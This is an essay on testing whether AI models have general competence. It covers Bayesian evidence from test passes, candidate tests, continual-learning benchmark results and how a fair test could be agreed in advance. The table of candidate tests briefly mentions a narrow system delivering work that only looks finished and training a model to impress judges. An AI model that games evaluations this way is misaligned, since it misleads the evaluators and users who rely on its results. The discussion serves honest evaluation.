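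Four researchers at the University of California San Diego had already argued in a Nature comment in February 2026 that human-level AI had arrived. Erika Johnson, writing for the university, describes their method as using increasingly demanding levels of evidence. The first level is adequate conversation. In a 2025 test, people took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time. The second includes winning gold medals at olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary discovery, which few people achieve. The researchers concluded that models had passed the first two levels, and that we don't require more than this of people.

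### How much a pass is worth

A result supports generality only to the extent that a broad but narrow system would have been unlikely to produce it. Suppose someone puts the chance that a model is general at 20%, and a general system would pass a certain test 90% of the time. If a narrow system would pass it 60% of the time, the estimate after a pass is

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.27.

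If a narrow system would pass only 5% of the time, the same pass is worth far more:

| Chance that a narrow system passes | Estimate after a pass | Estimate after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 27% | 6% |
| 5% | 82% | 3% |

In the first row, a failure changes the estimate more than a pass does, so tests of familiar work are better at ruling out generality than at establishing it.

Passing many tests is weaker evidence if the developer prepared the model for all of them, because a narrow system might then pass or fail them all together. Ten independent passes on tests of the first kind would raise the estimate from 20% to about 94%. In the extreme case, where the results always match, ten passes provide no more evidence than one and would raise the estimate only to 27%. OpenAI writes that Astra combines better computer use with "targeted training for professional environments", so both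 accounts predict good results in those environments.

The levels in the Nature comment have the same weakness. The higher levels are harder, but a narrow system isn't necessarily less likely to reach them. Olympiad problems are much harder than small talk, but developers can train a model on huge numbers of them. A medal is better evidence of general competence in a teenager, who could never have had that much practice. It is fair to draw different conclusions from the same medal, because a narrow learner is more likely to win it with a model's training than with a teenager's.

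Some sceptics' tests are just as weak. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but people who search through thousands of tasks would probably find a few such failures in a general system too. A failure would be stronger evidence against general competence if it persisted after the model had as much practice as an eight-year-old needs to learn the task.

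### Five candidate tests

| Test | General system | Broad but narrow system | How to game it | Run so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret tasks in an unseen format | Starts badly, then adapts | Stays poor until someone collects examples | Obtain or guess the format | Partly, by ARC Prize |
| Learning curves against people with matched priors | Gains about as much per example as people do | Gains little per example | Train on similar tasks beforehand | Partly, by ARC Prize |
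| A new job over several weeks | Improves and carries lessons over | Repeats early mistakes | Put advice about the job in the harness | In short or simulated versions |
| Fields left out of training | Improves there too | Improves only where it trained | Leave out a field that its neighbours cover | With small models |
| Work with no answer key | Notices poor work and changes course | Delivers work that only looks finished | Train the model to impress the judges | On a small scale |

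A secret format works only once. Developers had access to ARC-AGI-3's public games for months before Astra played the hidden ones, so the rules were new but the format was familiar. Even a small risk of a leak makes a secret test much less valuable. Suppose a narrow system passes the secret version 5% of the time and a leaked version 90% of the time. If the chance of a leak is one in five, the narrow system's overall chance of passing rises to 22%. A pass then raises the estimated probability that a system is generally competent from 20% to only 51%, compared with 82% if there were no risk of a leak.

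Testers need more than one measurement to draw a learning curve. For example, people might get 50% of answers right after 10 examples of an invented filing system, 65% after 20 and 80% after 40, while a model gets 70%, 72% and 74%. The model is ahead at first because it knows more about filing systems in general, but it learns much less from the next 30 examples. Testers can't match people's prior knowledge to the model's exactly, but they could choose people who know similar systems well and compare only the improvement in scores. They should also use tasks that leave room for improvement, because a model that starts at 98% can gain at most two percentage points.

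Only developers can leave a field out of targeted training and check whether the next model improves in it anyway. If the model improved by 20 points in the fields it trained on and 15 in the omitted one, the result would be hard to explain by separate coverage of each field, but that would be the better explanation if the omitted field improved by only 1 point. An outsider should pick the field at random, since a developer could otherwise omit one that closely resembles a field it trains on, such as Portuguese contract law when Spanish contract law is kept. Removing the field from pretraining as well would make this a test of withheld knowledge, which is harder to arrange.

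Some work has no answer key, such as developing machine learning methods or running small businesses. To test an AI on such work, testers need to measure how often capable people fail at it under the same conditions. Polished writing can easily impress the people judging the results. Testers can partly avoid this problem by waiting for outcomes, such as whether another laboratory reproduces a finding or whether a business still has customers after a year.

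### Learning on the job

A good employee is usually more useful in the fourth week than in the first. To test whether a model improves in this way, researchers have to separate what it learned on the job from what it could do already. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, do this by running each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once with a fresh start for every problem. They then calculate

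gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

If a system scores 0.2 without experience and 0.4 with it, and the maximum is 1, the gain is 25%, because the score rose by 0.2 out of a possible 0.8. A model that learns nothing from experience has a gain of zero, however high its score.

In one of the six tasks used by Asawa and colleagues, the system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database that has obscure names and stores some prices in cents and others in dollars. A system that learns these conventions early needs fewer queries later, until a migration halfway through changes some of them. The researchers found that models often held on to early mistakes despite feedback that their answers were wrong.

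The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the prompt, gained 25.4% on average. A dedicated memory system called ACE, running on GPT-5.4, cost about twice as much and gained 8.6%, while GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with a plain history. Similarly, with PRO-LONG, a complete log helped more than a model's own notes. The models are from spring 2026 or earlier. Experts confirmed that the tasks were learnable, but there is no human score to show whether 25% is poor.

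Newer models also learn from earlier tasks, but this mostly helps them get started faster. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave five agents sequences of related machine learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. One copy of each agent kept its files and history, while another started afresh every time. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the copies with experience led by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale. By the deadline, the average lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents were still ahead of their fresh copies. The experienced copies of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol finished slightly behind the fresh ones.

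So experience saved time but did little for the final result. A narrow system that reuses its old code would also save time, so the early lead is only weak evidence of generality. The lack of a final gain is also weak evidence against generality, because the fresh copies already did well and may have left little to improve. Qin and colleagues also gave agents written lessons from earlier tasks, either relevant or shuffled. Relevant lessons changed how the agents began and what they tried, but did not reliably produce better solutions.

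The largest test, *Continual Learning Exam* (CLE Team, 2026), is closer to real employment. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 series of five assignments each, covering 89 jobs. In one series, a chip engineer works out which bug fixes an old processor design needs, patches it, and then writes a notice for customers who bought the faulty chips. The later assignments depend on findings from the earlier ones. Claude Opus 5 did best, completing 47.7% of assignments when it could revise each one once after feedback. It finished all five assignments in 28 of the 120 series.

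The 47.7% figure measures competence more than learning. To pass an assignment, an agent has to meet all of about 27 criteria, and if it fails one assignment it loses the rest of the series. Opus 5 passed 86% of the assignments it reached at the first stage, then 66%, 69%, 85% and 70% at the later stages. The pass rate did not fall steadily even though the later checklists are longer, but the series that remained were probably the easier ones. *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that measuring the effect of accumulated knowledge would require a matched run in which the agent forgets everything between series.

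Experience can even make an agent worse. *The Agent's First Day* (2026) repeated 50 workplace scenarios on a second day with different details. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 0.42 on the first day and 0.36 on the second, when it could use lessons from the first. The software recorded lessons only about steps the agent had missed, so easy tasks produced few lessons, and those could mislead it. The lessons generally helped on hard tasks. The lower score looks more like a fault in one memory system than a limit on what models can learn.

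None of these tests covers weeks of work in a real job. *MetaClaw* (2026) simulates 44 workdays with corrective feedback, but each day in its first part consists of 10 to 15 questions. The most useful next step would be to give human newcomers the same assignments as the models. If the humans improved steadily and the models didn't, that would be much stronger evidence than any score so far.

### When critics change the test

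The Nature comment objects that industry leaders often judge AI by profitability and demand perfect reliability, instant learning or revolutionary discoveries, which nobody demands of individual people. The objection is fair for perfect reliability and revolutionary discoveries. Failing a test that general systems usually fail is also weak evidence against generality. If a general system would make a revolutionary discovery 30% of the time and a narrow one 1% of the time, a failure lowers the estimated probability that a system is general only from 20% to 15%. But people do expect one another to learn. An employer would worry about an accountant who still made the same mistakes with the firm's software after a month.

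Another complaint about sceptics is that they invent a new test whenever AI passes the old one. The usual reply is that the old test turned out to be a bad proxy. In the discussion of *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, Bouchard gives the example of IQ tests. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus scored well above 100, but hardly anybody concluded that they were AGI, because a score that predicts many other abilities in people need not predict them in a language model. It would be silly to keep using a test after learning that it is a bad proxy.

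The reply can also be used to avoid ever conceding the argument. When a reader asked what a model would have to do to show progress in learning from video, Bouchard named a promising system but would not accept higher benchmark scores as automatic proof of progress, preferring to judge the underlying technical ideas. That may be a sensible way to follow research, but it doesn't give an opponent a definite result to aim for.

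One way to tell whether replacing a test is justified or just an excuse is to check whether a clearly narrow system can pass the old one. Deep Blue did this for chess, and small networks that can only solve grid puzzles largely did it for ARC-AGI-1, scoring about 45%. No such system has yet passed ARC-AGI-3's hidden games. A sceptic can still say that those games cover too little, but has less reason to dismiss them as a test that any narrow program could pass.

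ARC Prize has a good defence against the charge of moving the goalposts, because it said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It has also admitted that it was wrong to expect AI to need more moves than people. Companies can also move the goalposts in the opposite direction. OpenAI's charter sets a threshold based on the ability to do most of the work that is valuable, while Brockman now calls AGI a spiritual concept and Altman, according to Information Age, calls it an "irrelevant marketing term".

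### Terms to agree on beforehand

Both sides should write down the probability of a pass before the test. Suppose a believer says 80% and a sceptic says 10%. A pass then multiplies the odds in favour of the believer's view by 8, and a failure divides them by 4.5. If the sceptic also says 80%, neither result changes the odds, and they should look for another test.

They also need to agree on the details that people usually argue about afterwards, including the exact model, its harness, the budget, the number of attempts and the pass mark. The developer should freeze the weights before anyone writes the tasks, and the testers should publish every run. People in the comparison group need the same documents, notes and software as the model, and enough pay to keep trying. Two controls would help expose a bad test: a copy of the model that forgets everything each day, and a system that everyone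 agrees is narrow. If the narrow system passes, the result shouldn't count for either side.

For example, testers could randomly draw 12 desk jobs from a national list of occupations. In each job, the model and ten newcomers would each work for 20 days. The model would pass a job if by the end it performed at least as well as the median newcomer, had improved at least as much since the first week, and had clearly outperformed its forgetful copy. It would pass the whole test if it passed at least 8 of the 12 jobs.

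Suppose a general system would pass each job 80% of the time, and a narrow one 30% of the time because its training happened to cover the work. If the jobs are independent, the general system passes the whole test 93% of the time and the narrow one about 1% of the time. If the initial probability that a system is general is 20%, a pass would raise it to 96% and a failure would lower it to 2%. The real figures would be less extreme, since some desk jobs are similar and a model's abilities may fall between these two cases.

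The newcomers would work 2,400 days in total. At $300 a day, that would cost $720,000, less than 0.2% of what Mercor paid its contractors in the first half of 2026. Getting developers to cooperate may be harder, because they would have to let an outsider check which of the 12 jobs their training data already covered.
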